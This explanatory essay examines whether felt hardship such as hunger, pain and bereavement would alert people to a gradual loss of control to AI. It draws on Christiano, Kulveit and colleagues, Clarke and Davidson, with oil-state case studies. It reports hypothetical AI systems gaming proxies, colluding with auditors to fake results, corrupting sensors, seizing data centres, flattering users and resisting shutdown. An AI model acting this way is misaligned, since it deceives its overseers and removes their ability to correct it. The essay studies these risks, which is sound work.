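# Hunger, pain and bereavement as warnings of a gradual loss of human control to AI

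## The claim that hunger, pain and death cannot be hidden by numbers

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace human work and judgment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) contrast it with the more familiar story of a powerful AI system seizing control all at once. People steer their institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying, because a state or company that needs workers must keep them alive and more or less willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems do the work instead, that need weakens and institutions may drift away from what people want. In the worst case, people end up unable to feed or protect themselves.

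Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) that AI systems could end up in charge even if they followed every instruction and never colluded with one another, because the firms and governments that hand over decisions to them outcompete the ones that hold back. This process takes years, which raises the question of whether people would notice it and stop it. Much of the disagreement is about how people find out that anything is getting worse.

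### When a number and the thing it measures come apart

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something people care about. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), which shaped much of the later writing on slow AI catastrophes, compares several proxies with the things they stand for, including reported crime with actual crime, and wealth on paper with effective control over resources. In both examples, the proxy is much easier to measure.

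Reported crime equals actual crime multiplied by the share of victims who report it. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and 60% of victims go to the police, which makes 600 reports. A police chief who prevents a tenth of the burglaries brings the figure down to 540. A chief who makes the paperwork so tedious that only 30% of victims report brings it down to 300 without preventing any burglaries, and looks more successful to anyone judging by the official number.

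Wealth can mislead people even when it is measured accurately. Christiano imagines investors whose shares in ever more profitable companies really do gain value each year. They try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that the money has had an effect. The investors can therefore watch their wealth grow without learning that it no longer buys any influence.

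People gamed figures long before AI, but Christiano expects the problem to get worse because of how machine-learning systems search for actions. Optimising a proxy means trying out actions and keeping the ones that raise the score, whether they improve the underlying thing or only the score. A human official considers a handful of options, most of them conventional, and rejects a few out of conscience or fear of exposure. A machine-learning system can try an enormous number, and the more it tries, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring action is a trick nobody thought to forbid. Tricks also tend to take less effort than real improvements, as discouraging a report is easier than preventing a burglary. Since the system earns no score for the real goal, nothing in its training pushes it back towards honest methods. This is a tendency, and the gap between the score and the real goal may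 stay small where the measure is hard to fake or where someone checks it independently.

Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) cites CompStat, the crime-statistics system that New York's police department introduced in the 1990s, where people tampered with the measurements and others eventually caught them. Clarke worries that outsiders can usually see into a human institution well enough to find cheating, but may not be able to see into an AI system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied under Clarke's post that machine-learning systems are easier to inspect than people, so replacing officials with them one at a time need not make cheating harder to find. Shah conceded that a single system doing the job of a whole institution would probably be more opaque.

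### The detection objection and the rejoinder about starvation

The detection objection holds that people would correct a slow AI-driven decline because they would notice real outcomes getting worse. One critic of Christiano's essay supported this objection with a story about George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented a practical method of optimisation in the late 1940s and later tried it on his own diet. Dantzig told his wife to serve whatever the computer prescribed, which turned out to include 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. The critic argued that people try a new tool on everything and quickly drop it where it fails.

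Dantzig could read the menu before eating from it, but people get no such preview with a system that already runs a police force or a pension fund. Christiano accepts that for a while people will spot bad proxies, improve them and add rules against abuse, but he expects this work to become too complicated for human reasoning as the systems grow.

A more direct reply to the detection objection is that people increasingly learn about their own lives through metrics. Someone with high blood pressure usually feels nothing and finds out from a cuff. Most people who believe their town has become safer have read a figure or a headline rather than counted burglaries. People see their savings as a number on a screen. Such knowledge is mediated, meaning that it reaches a person only through a report, a metric, a device or an adviser. If AI systems produce the readings as well as the outcomes, checking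 the readings verifies very little. Christiano takes this much further, arguing that police forces that work to raise people's reported sense of security may end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints, and that lawmakers who optimise for seeming to solve problems may damage the public's ability to perceive problems at all.

The rejoinder to all this is blunt. A starving person needs no dashboard.

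Readers raised a version of this claim when they discussed the paper by Kulveit and colleagues on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. One commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning office with the message that "everyone is starving while we build gold statues in favor of AI gods". The commenter accepted that AI might concentrate power in a few hands, but couldn't construct a plausible path from there to a world in which no human holds power and the remaining humans slowly starve. Even if the media had already brainwashed a tenth of the population into preferring the statues to food, the commenter suggested, everybody else would see that and resist. The commenter called this position far from conclusive and asked for a concrete story in which each step was believable.

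The worst outcomes that writers on gradual disempowerment fear are physical, and any gradual path to mass starvation passes through a period when many people are hungry but still alive. False statistics might hide a loss of safety or influence for decades, but hungry people feel their hunger whatever the official figures show. They know it is bad without an expert explaining it, and they have every reason to want it to end. People would therefore notice the decline before it became a catastrophe, and its slowness would give them time to respond.

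This argument is serious partly because it doesn't require people to be clever or well informed. But it assumes that an obvious disaster produces a response, and one of the paper's own authors questioned that assumption in the same discussion. The author wrote that the incentives some politicians face already lead them to leave citizens in terrible material conditions, which would mean that a failure can continue even when it is obvious to everyone.

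### What counts as a hard floor

A hard-floor outcome is a loss that the person suffering it can feel without any instrument or report. The term covers hunger, physical pain and the death of someone the person knew. It excludes many serious losses that nobody feels, such as their vote coming to matter less or their share of the country's wealth shrinking while their pay holds steady.

People feel hunger and pain in their own bodies. Hunger returns several times a day, and a hungry person knows what would end it, even if they don't know why the food has run out. Pain is less informative, because a person can hurt for years without knowing why, and a drug can relieve the pain without healing the injury.

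Bereavement works differently because people experience individual deaths, while the danger to a society lies in the death rate. To take invented but realistic figures, suppose a woman knows 150 people and 1% of the population dies in an ordinary year. She can expect 1.5 deaths a year among the people she knows. If the death rate rises by a third, a country of 60 million has an extra 200,000 deaths every year, a disaster on the scale of a war, but she can expect only two deaths a year. If the deaths are independent of one another, her chance of losing two or more acquaintances in a given year rises from about 44% to about 59%. Many people would therefore have an ordinary year during the disaster, while many others would already have had a terrible year before it began.

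Each mourner feels the loss fully but learns almost nothing about whether deaths are rising. Somebody has to count the deaths to find that out, and others can delay or falsify that count like any other statistic. But if the extra deaths all happen in one village or factory, the neighbours can notice the increase without statistics.

Hunger and pain have a milder form of the same problem. People can feel their own hunger but not how many others are hungry, and the imagined politician's slogan is about "everyone". A hungry voter can confirm only one case directly. For the rest, that voter depends on neighbours, the news, or the kind of official figure that the rejoinder was supposed to make unnecessary.

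### Four steps from a felt loss to a correction

To end a loss, people have to feel it, recognise it as abnormal, trace it to its cause, and act while they still have the means to force a change.

These steps can fail separately, as when a faulty boiler leaks carbon monoxide, which has no smell, and gives everyone in the house a headache. Someone has to notice that the headaches are unusual, which is hard in January when many of the neighbours have flu. Someone then has to connect them with the boiler, perhaps because they fade at work and return in the evening, and the family has to get out while they can still walk. The gas makes all of this harder because it dulls their thinking. One person who went through such a poisoning recalled phoning the emergency services, managing about one word a second, and being unable to make sense of the operator's question about a smell in the room. A cheap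 alarm would have warned the family far better than the headaches did, which is a problem for the view that sensation is more trustworthy than instruments.

In most writing on slow AI failure, the problem arises after people feel a loss, when they fail to recognise it as abnormal or to attribute it to the system or decision that caused it. Christiano expects recognition to fail because he doubts there will be a single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, in part because many of them really will be getting richer for a while. He also expects attribution to fail, with much of the public having a vague sense that something is off and backing reform movements that aim at the wrong targets.

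People need leverage to force a change. They can use or withhold their labour, taxes, votes, purchases and military service, and in the last resort they can revolt. Mowshowitz puts most weight on rulers' need for people to do the work, and expects that need to disappear. Clarke adds reasons why people might fail to act even when they can see the cause. A police chief may realise that a crime-prediction program is producing unfair results but keep it because dropping it would raise the department's reported crime and damage the chief's career. Every other chief is in the same position, so a department that drops the program alone would be the only one to suffer these consequences. Companies that profit from such systems can also lobby against restrictions, and a society may become so dependent on the systems that it can't function without them.

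Given these steps, the gold-statues campaign needs more than hungry voters. The voters must also see hunger as abnormal, blame the statues instead of the weather or a foreign enemy, and have votes that still have some influence. The rejoinder is convincing that people would feel the hunger, but it assumes the other three conditions.

Whether that assumption is safe is largely a historical question, and the cases below follow the order of the steps. The first two cases are published stories of AI failure and oil-funded states where citizens live in comfort with little political say. They come before the steps because a decline that never affected food, pain or death would give nobody a hard-floor loss to feel. The remaining cases concern whether people feel a loss at all (opioids and AI companions), recognise it as abnormal (the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar), identify its cause (drug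 injuries and automated benefit decisions), and act in time (two famines and the ruin of England's handloom weavers).

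## Food, pain and death in three stories of AI failure

Hunger, pain or bereavement can warn people of a gradual loss of control to AI only if that loss causes it. In several accounts of AI failure, everyone stays fed and comfortable, while others end in mass death. Readers of the same essay have disagreed about which of these outcomes its author meant. Three accounts have shaped the debate: Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, a longer story he wrote in 2021, and the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues.

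### Getting richer while losing control

Nobody goes hungry in the first half of *What failure looks like*. Companies, police forces and legislatures pursue proxies, and people grow richer while they gradually lose control over society. Christiano adds that appearing prosperous is itself one of the easily measured goals that the whole system pursues. For a while, this goal offers some protection against a hidden famine, because people know whether they have food at home. As long as their impressions count towards the measure of prosperity, the easiest way to look prosperous is probably to keep them fed.

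Some people do get hurt in this world, where Christiano expects companies to turn eventually to extortion and theft, and police forces to coerce citizens. The victims feel these losses, but each one looks like an ordinary crime, and their neighbours may be better off than ever. People still have votes, money and governments that can act, but a state that slows AI down soon falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Later, any large attempt at repair meets resistance from millions of AI systems pursuing their own simple goals.

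Readers disagreed about whether daily life in this world would be pleasant. One commenter on an early critique of the essay pictured everyone alive leading a great life, better from moment to moment than life today, but with little say over the future. The commenter still counted this as a loss of more than 99% of the future's potential value. The figure depends on what AI researchers call the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a spacefaring civilisation could eventually use. If human wishes decide what happens to almost none of it, most of what people could have made of the future is lost, even though nobody notices the loss in daily life. The commenter had described this reading to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. They found the essay convincing as a picture of a world where daily life gets worse.

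The commenter seems to have read Christiano correctly on this point. Another participant found a remark where Christiano wrote that AI would probably still increase people's absolute wealth, and that the problem was their shrinking share of influence over the future.

Clarke treats the question as open and sketches four possible worlds. In the worst, people become so much weaker than AI systems that they slowly die out, much as insect species do today. In another, medicine has cured disease and ageing, but people understand little of what goes on around them and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities. The other two worlds are better than the present. In one, people keep a little influence and use perhaps 1% of the cosmic endowment. In the other, they lead fairly worthwhile lives because the proxies, after many corrections, came to capture much of what they value. Clarke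 thinks Christiano had the 1% world in mind but doesn't see why it should be the most likely.

Of these four worlds, only the one where people die out clearly involves a hard-floor outcome, and even there it depends on how they die out. A population also disappears if people have too few children, which causes no hunger or early deaths.

The comfortable period may be short in any case. The second half of *What failure looks like* describes a future in which some AI systems seek influence. They emerge because training rewards systems that behave well, and behaving well is a good way to gain influence. They stay useful and harmless as long as people could recover from losing them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of automation failures, and people can't regain control. Christiano warns that people who are good at catching small failures early may never see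 a medium-sized one that would frighten them into acting.

A reader later complained that the essay's wording made this violence easy to overlook. Christiano agreed that the phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, and guessed that an armed takeover might come roughly a year after things go badly wrong. His median expectation was that people would avoid the catastrophe. But if it did come on that schedule, people would have good incomes until the war, with no long period of mild hunger to learn from.

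### A society that checks whether anyone is dying

Christiano's 2021 story meets almost all the conditions of the detection objection. People repeatedly look for harm, find it and fix it. Christiano didn't offer the story as a forecast. In it, society handles AI more competently than Christiano expects, alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is harder, and the outcome is worse.

The early failures are almost comic. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report an excellent quarter when there was no revenue. In a war game, drones find that they can corrupt communications to make a city look fine, so they let the enemy take it. People respond by penalising frauds that are discovered later, auditing the auditors, and adding enough cameras and satellites that no single broken link can hide a disaster.

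Physical danger produces the strongest response. Drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to an owner. People act while they still can, installing automated defences in cities and using new rules and surveillance to make attacks traceable again. AI systems then learn to leave people alone, because someone will be held responsible for the damage. Christiano remarks that the situation never becomes as terrifying as it might, because people try so hard to fix it first.

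The test people use to decide whether they're safe eventually fails. Nobody really understands the rules, or the treaties that keep the peace between states, but people trust the treaties because "we can tell that no one is dying". By this time machines have built most of the sensors and the communications network, and every system has learned to avoid anything that leads to a report of trouble. For years the systems avoid such reports by protecting people, but they can also avoid them by taking over the reporting. In the end the machines seize data centres, corrupt or destroy sensors, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, so that the records show good news forever.

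Without the sensors, people could still notice a cluster of deaths among their neighbours, but they could not notice a massacre on another continent if every picture from there passed through a machine-built network. People would therefore notice a takeover that spread slowly from town to town. Christiano's ending works because the machines overcome the sensors and the people at about the same time.

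People do have leverage earlier in the story, and some know they are about to lose it. They could shut down the new factories and let experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and meanwhile people are getting beautiful new homes and products they love. Christiano guesses that it would take 3 to 30 years to go from a world that is merely strange to explosive technological growth. The story is near the short end of that range, and Christiano thinks a much slower version would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

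Christiano also doubts that any real society would be so competent and united. In a messier variant, AI systems commit fraud and theft widely and much earlier, everyone argues, and society's ways of correcting mistakes break down as civilisation collapses. People in that version feel the harm early but still fail to prevent the collapse.

### How food could become unaffordable

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human control that people might feel for years. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but keep or gain wealth, from absolute disempowerment, in which people also struggle to meet basic needs.

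Relative disempowerment can be painless. People live on income from shares or state payments while their wages shrink as a fraction of the economy. Crime falls and public services improve. The economy grows quickly, but most of the growth eventually goes into computing infrastructure that serves no human purpose. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural side to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who can make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

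Absolute disempowerment affects people through prices. AI operations need land, energy and raw materials, and so do farms and homes. If an AI company can earn more from land or energy than a farmer can, it can outbid the farmer. Food and heating then become more expensive even as the economy as a whole grows. Companies may also stop making things for customers who have little money, and the supply chains that people need to survive may deteriorate.

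Suppose a household spends 15% of its income on food, its income grows by 3% a year, and food prices rise by 10% a year. If it keeps buying the same food, the bill takes 29% of its income after ten years, 56% after twenty, and all of it after about 29 years. A poorer household that starts out spending half its income on food reaches that point in ten or eleven years. Both households would notice the change without an official price index. But the poorer one would go hungry about 18 years before the other, which for most of that time would merely find food expensive. The first people to feel hunger would therefore be those with the least money to spend on fighting it.

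Some comforts would stay cheap. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an economy with abundant machine thinking could offer engaging virtual worlds full of AI characters, and drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind. They don't argue that people would use these to forget their hunger, but the combination could dampen it, weakening the feeling while its cause remains. Hunger is hard to dampen for long, because people who stop eating die regardless of how they feel. Anger is easier to dampen, and a hungry population needs some anger to force a change.

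The order of events also makes hardship a poor warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple economic model in which wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before machines can do every task, so workers would have some of their best years shortly before their worst. By the time their pay fell, employers would need them less, and the state would get more of its revenue from AI profits than from workers, much as an oil-funded government relies on oil. Police and armies that relied on AI could also predict unrest and stop it before it grew.

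Kulveit and colleagues concede that brutal systems have existed throughout history, but argue that all of them depended on people, which left people with some influence and made the systems "eventually collapse if they fail to support basic human needs". They give no examples of such collapses, and a system can starve a great many people before it collapses. Still, their argument points to a weakness in the rejoinder about starvation. Hunger has constrained rulers partly because hungry people can't work or fight well, which harms the ruler too. If machines do the working and fighting, people's hunger harms the ruler much less, even though they feel it just as much.

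They make a parallel argument about ideologies. An ideology that kills its followers tends to die with them, which has limited how much harm any ideology could do. If AI systems can sustain an ideology by themselves, that limit disappears.

No one knows how far this might go. Kulveit and colleagues think human extinction is plausible, because keeping people flourishing takes a lot of resources. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance that people gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction at 50%. Critch expected people to die from pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all of these, with the last survivors most likely dying in the 2040s. This is one researcher's judgement, not the output of a model, but people would certainly feel the gradual decline he describes.

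### Why people might be unable to go back

People who feel a loss still have to be able to undo its cause. Clarke describes five mechanisms that could prevent anyone from reversing a bad situation. One is competition, which puts any police department or company that gives up AI alone at a disadvantage. Another is lobbying by those who profit. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019, as legislators tried to regulate it.

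Honest disagreement makes things worse, because defenders of the system can point to rising figures while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better. The fourth mechanism is dependence, which Clarke illustrates with electricity. If researchers announced that electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would try to modify the grid or discredit the research, but they would be very unlikely to switch it off. A society that relies on AI doctors and lawyers may close most of its medical and law schools, leaving nobody able to take the work back.

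Finally, the AI systems may resist being shut down, because a shutdown would lower their scores. Clarke expects narrow systems to use only small tricks, such as giving better police protection to people who don't file complaints. More general systems could split the opposition or cut funding for research into better AI. Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, considered dependence and resistance the main reasons to expect lock-in and the other three less important.

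If Shah is right, people most need help with their dependence on AI systems and with those systems' resistance, and hunger helps least with these two problems. Mass hunger would settle the argument about whether things were going well and make lobbying for the system much harder. It might even persuade rival states to cooperate. But it would deepen dependence, because hungry people can't easily risk shutting down the systems that deliver what food there is, and it wouldn't make those systems less resistant.

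Two of Clarke's historical precedents involve physical suffering. One is the adoption of farming, which arguably made human life worse for thousands of years. Crowded settlements spread epidemics, farm work wore people down, and a few starchy crops replaced a varied diet. Clarke acknowledges that researchers dispute this account. But if it is right, people were hungrier and sicker and still couldn't go back to foraging, because their communities had grown too large to live that way and had lost many of the skills. Larger farming populations also overpowered the remaining foragers. And because the change took many generations, malnourished farmers had little reason to think their condition was abnormal.

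New Zealand is a closer match. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there. They sold land to the British for guns, metal tools and other things, and at first the trade made them better off. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. They later broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars, and by 1872 they had a lot of influence over the country's future.

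People had felt the danger much earlier. In the Musket Wars, tribes with guns devastated tribes without them. The deaths were obvious, but the threat came from other tribes, so each tribe sensibly traded for more guns. The Māori suffered painful losses and understood them correctly, but their response drew them further into the arrangement through which they later lost control. Clarke regards such precedents as far from decisive evidence about AI, but this one shows that a strong signal can produce the wrong response even when everybody behaves reasonably.

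### Would anyone let people starve?

The commenter who imagined the gold-statues campaign had first listed three features of today's world that made complete disempowerment look unlikely. One of the paper's authors replied that people could be seriously disempowered without any of the three fully breaking down, and expected the one concerning AI rights to give way first. The commenter then brought up the statues and asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. The author had identified a weak point but fell short of explaining how shareholders could starve.

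Tom Davidson, another sceptic, tried to construct such a story in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He starts from the view that if people stop earning wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their users don't share, a few people will probably hold enormous power. Everyone else may lose out badly, but humans stay in control. Davidson also makes the detection objection explicitly, and expects the incentive to respond to be strongest if everyone faced absolute disempowerment.

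Davidson then argues against that position with a story in which about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. People have to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value to the systems' own ends and leave people the rest. They adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable, and they prefer AI advisers that flatter them to ones that warn them. Davidson says the people at the top don't get together to stop it partly because it won't kill them. The universe goes to waste by human standards, but the elites remain comfortable, so their selfish reasons to act are weak.

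The story is plausible because it never threatens people's survival. It becomes much harder to believe when Davidson extends it until everyone dies, since people would see death coming and try hard to coordinate. The extension needs many decades of cultural change in which people come either to see AI systems as superior successors worth dying for or to take every warning as a personal insult. Davidson found the extended story more convincing than expected but still thought changes on that scale unlikely. Davidson guessed that, if AI companies have solved alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

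In the discussion under Davidson's post, one of the paper's co-authors replied that holding power formally isn't the same as having it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how they do it or where the money goes. A reader objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion, and one was executed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't help the detection argument much, because Charles I certainly felt his loss of power.

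A second co-author suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a century and then lets their AI do as it pleases. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others to do the same. Again, nobody who makes the decision goes hungry. In the same discussion, one participant gave some support to the paper's historical claim, observing that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. The participant attributed this to the governments' need for their citizens.

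A simpler reason for doubt is that food is cheap. One sceptic in the LessWrong discussion of the original paper estimated that feeding everyone would cost around 1% of the world's economic output. With output of roughly $110 trillion and a little over 8 billion people, that is less than 40 cents per person a day, enough for staple grain and not much else. But even if the estimate is somewhat low, if AI makes the economy many times larger, whoever controls it could keep everybody alive for a tiny fraction of their income.

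The sceptic's opponent replied by comparing two companies. Each spends $10,000 a month on labour, but one employs a human and five AI workers, and the other employs ten AI workers. Investors will back the company with ten. This comparison explains why the human loses the job, but the human starves only if nobody else provides food. The opponent therefore applied the same reasoning to countries, arguing that a state that supports its people might lose to one that spends everything on power.

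The size of that disadvantage depends on what the support costs. Suppose a country's growth is proportional to the share of output it reinvests, and a country that reinvests everything grows by 30% a year. A rival that spends 1% of its output on feeding people and reinvests the rest grows by 29.7%. After ten years the first country is only about 2% ahead, which gives it little reason to let people starve. The pressure becomes serious if competition for land and energy makes food much more expensive, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, or if people expect more than basic food. The opponent pointed out that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would cost close to today's entire output. Living standards could therefore drop a long way before competition forced any country to let people starve.

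The same sceptic doubted that governments and companies would still fail to coordinate by the time industry was "literally boiling the oceans". That seems right, because a dying planet is hard to explain away. But the sceptic also thought it quite plausible that more than half of humanity would die in conflicts during a rapid AI transition. The doubt was only about whether all people would lose power, so it gives little reason to hope that visible danger keeps people alive.

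### When the first hard-floor loss would come

None of these accounts includes dates, but each implies an order of events. The table lists the two versions of gradual disempowerment separately because they differ most in the order they imply.

| Account | What happens beforehand | When hunger, pain or death first rises | Leverage left at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *What failure looks like* | Incomes rise while control slips away; scattered extortion and coercion | Widespread death comes with the final cascade of failures, perhaps about a year after things go off the rails | Almost none; states could have slowed down earlier, at a high price |
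| Christiano's 2021 story | A boom, with frauds and drone threats that people fix | The early threats cause limited harm; mass death, if it comes, arrives with the takeover | Plenty during the early threats, none during the takeover |
| Kulveit and colleagues, relative version | Growth, low crime and good public services | Possibly never | Votes and money remain, but they influence less and less |
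| Kulveit and colleagues, absolute version | Wages rise and then collapse; necessities become dearer | Hunger spreads over years, starting with the poorest | Some votes and property; labour and taxes count for little, and protest is difficult |

Only the absolute version includes a long period of worsening hunger in which people could react. Sceptics also find this version the hardest to believe, largely because they expect people to react.

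## Oil-funded states: comfort with little political say

Some governments already depend on oil wealth that few of their citizens help produce. A small workforce pumps the oil, foreigners buy it, and the money goes to the state. Kulveit and colleagues use these countries as a precedent for gradual disempowerment. Citizens of some oil states live comfortably under rulers they can't remove, while in others parents still lose children to poverty despite the country's large oil revenues.

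### Why a government with oil needs its people less

In economics, rent is income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, rather than from working. Beblawi (1987) noted that economists had long distrusted rent because people receive it without effort. Ross (2001) explains in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that Beblawi defined a rentier state as one where foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help to generate it while the majority share or spend it.

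The modern theory began with a 1970 essay on Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy observed that a government with enough oil money can grow without taxing anyone, which leaves it free to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers, including Beblawi and the political scientist Giacomo Luciani, reversed the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation".

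A ruler who needs taxes has to persuade people to pay them, and historians of early modern England and France have argued that people demanded representation in return. Rulers with oil money don't need this bargain. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal showing that the discovery of oil made rulers in Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. Oil money also pays for jobs and favours that make people less likely to demand a say, and it lets the state stop independent groups from forming. If favours fail, oil money can pay for soldiers and police.

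Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. A country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points because of its oil, after allowing for income, religion and how democratic it had been five years earlier. The loss was largest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points over five years, compared with 0.16 points if the average income were $8,000.

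Exports of metals and other minerals had an effect similar to that of oil, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers.

The evidence on how oil harms democracy is weaker. If oil does so by replacing taxes, then including taxes in the calculation should shrink oil's remaining effect, but it shrank by only 17%. Government spending accounted for 7% and military spending for 6%. Taxes affected democracy at first but had no clear effect after two or three years. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross cites, doubted any link between taxes and democracy, pointing out that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

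### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from oil and other natural resources. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, the decade when Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman and Teodoro Obiang did so in Equatorial Guinea. Both autocrats ruled into the next century, and ordinary people could not vote them out.

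*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares child mortality in Oman and Equatorial Guinea. In Oman, 159 of every thousand children born in 1971 died young. By 2010 the figure was 9, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109, which was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa, although the country had plenty of money to prevent these deaths. The president's small entourage controlled the oil wealth, and most people remained in abject poverty.

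Average income was a very poor proxy for how well people lived in Equatorial Guinea. The parents didn't need a better measure to know that their children had died, but for about forty years this hard-floor loss brought them nothing like Oman's clinics.

Oil didn't automatically bring Oman its clinics either. When the country discovered oil in the mid-1960s, its ruler was Sultan Said, Qaboos's father, who hated debt and refused to share the new wealth. In 1968 the government planned to spend 75% of its budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. Said thought schools would encourage rebellion and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

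A rebellion had begun in Dhofar, in southern Oman, in 1965, and by 1968 its leaders were openly Marxist and wanted to overthrow the whole regime. Eibl and Hertog report that hunger, oppression and the promise of progress did more than Marxism to motivate ordinary fighters. The rebels could see living standards rising in neighbouring Gulf countries while Oman's oil income grew, so they had good reason to think their poverty was abnormal and to blame the Sultan for it.

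This case largely fits the detection objection, because people felt a loss, recognised it as abnormal, identified the cause and acted while they could still threaten the government. In July 1970, after a second rebel group had attacked targets in the Omani heartland, Qaboos deposed his father with British support. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 but still came to only 92% of revenue. The number of pupils rose from 750 to 10,000 within months, and schools increased from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil income had grown enough to pay for soldiers as well as schools, so the new Sultan kept spending heavily on the army. By 1976 he had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

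The rebels had demanded a republic and a share of the wealth. Omanis got hospitals and schools, but the monarchy survived. Eibl and Hertog expect this outcome, because oil lets rulers provide welfare at little cost to themselves while keeping control of policy. They expect rulers who face no such threat to keep most of the money, as Obiang's circle did.

The two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison proves little by itself. Comparing Oman before and after 1970 gives better evidence, because the country, its religion and its oil stayed the same while the threat grew and the ruler changed. But British officials had also pressed for development, and Oman's rulers might have responded differently without that pressure.

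Eibl and Hertog therefore looked for the same pattern worldwide. They used data from countries without an organised mass movement against the regime to estimate how each country with one would otherwise have developed. Over the 15 years after such a movement began, secondary school enrolment in oil-rich countries where it wanted to take over the central government ended up 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without such a threat. Access to healthcare and education also became more equal. They found no consistent improvement where rebels wanted to break away, or where the government had no oil money.

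Who got clinics therefore seems to have depended on who had leverage. Before 1970 the Sultan had little need for Omanis' labour or taxes, but some Omanis had guns and a plausible chance of taking the capital.

### What a comfortable citizen can feel

Once the clinics and schools are open, citizens have little physical reason to object to their government. Lacking a vote doesn't hurt the way hunger does, and people who have never had one may not see its absence as a loss. They do notice the benefits. For *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021), researchers asked Qataris to choose between subsidies and kinds of state spending. The answers produced a clear and reliable ranking, so people in a comfortable oil state evidently know which payments they would miss most.

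When the payments shrink, citizens might discover how little influence they have. Jordan had little oil but depended on foreign aid and on money its citizens sent home from abroad. When both fell in the 1980s, according to a study Ross cites, Jordanians pressed harder for political representation. The discomfort behind this demand arose only after the money had begun to run out.

Gulf rulers have tried hard to avoid that moment. The Baker Institute's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* describes an earlier squeeze on public finances in which none of the six Gulf monarchies raised energy prices or brought back taxes they had abolished during the boom. Dubai raised energy prices modestly in 2011, but the uprisings that spread across the Arab world that year delayed increases elsewhere until 2014.

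Many Saudis complained about the higher prices on social media, and some attacked ministers and even members of the royal family. Others supported the change. More cautious people posted portraits of King Abdullah without any words. Citizens clearly felt the loss and knew who had caused it. The delay suggests that their rulers feared them, at least while other Arab governments were falling. This fear kept fuel cheap for a few more years, but it gave citizens no control over the next decision about prices.

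Kulveit and colleagues worry that payments also give the state power over the people who receive them. A government that depends on taxes loses money if it ruins its taxpayers, whereas one that hands out the money can threaten to withhold it. Someone with no other income then has a strong reason to keep quiet.

In Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, most residents are foreign workers without citizenship. These economies need a great deal of human labour to build houses and staff shops, but the workers have even less political say than citizens do. An employer can usually replace a worker who complains, and a worker who loses a job may also lose the right to stay. Necessary work gives people leverage only if they are hard to replace and can refuse to do it. Citizens live partly on these workers' labour, much as everyone might one day live on the work of machines.

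### Does oil really prevent democracy?

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that oil does no general harm to democracy. Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that nobody has measured, such as their colonial history or the strength of their institutions before they found it. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using records going back to 1800. They found no systematic tendency for countries to become less democratic as their income from oil and other resources grew. In Ross's own study, the effect of oil was also no longer statistically significant when he compared countries with themselves.

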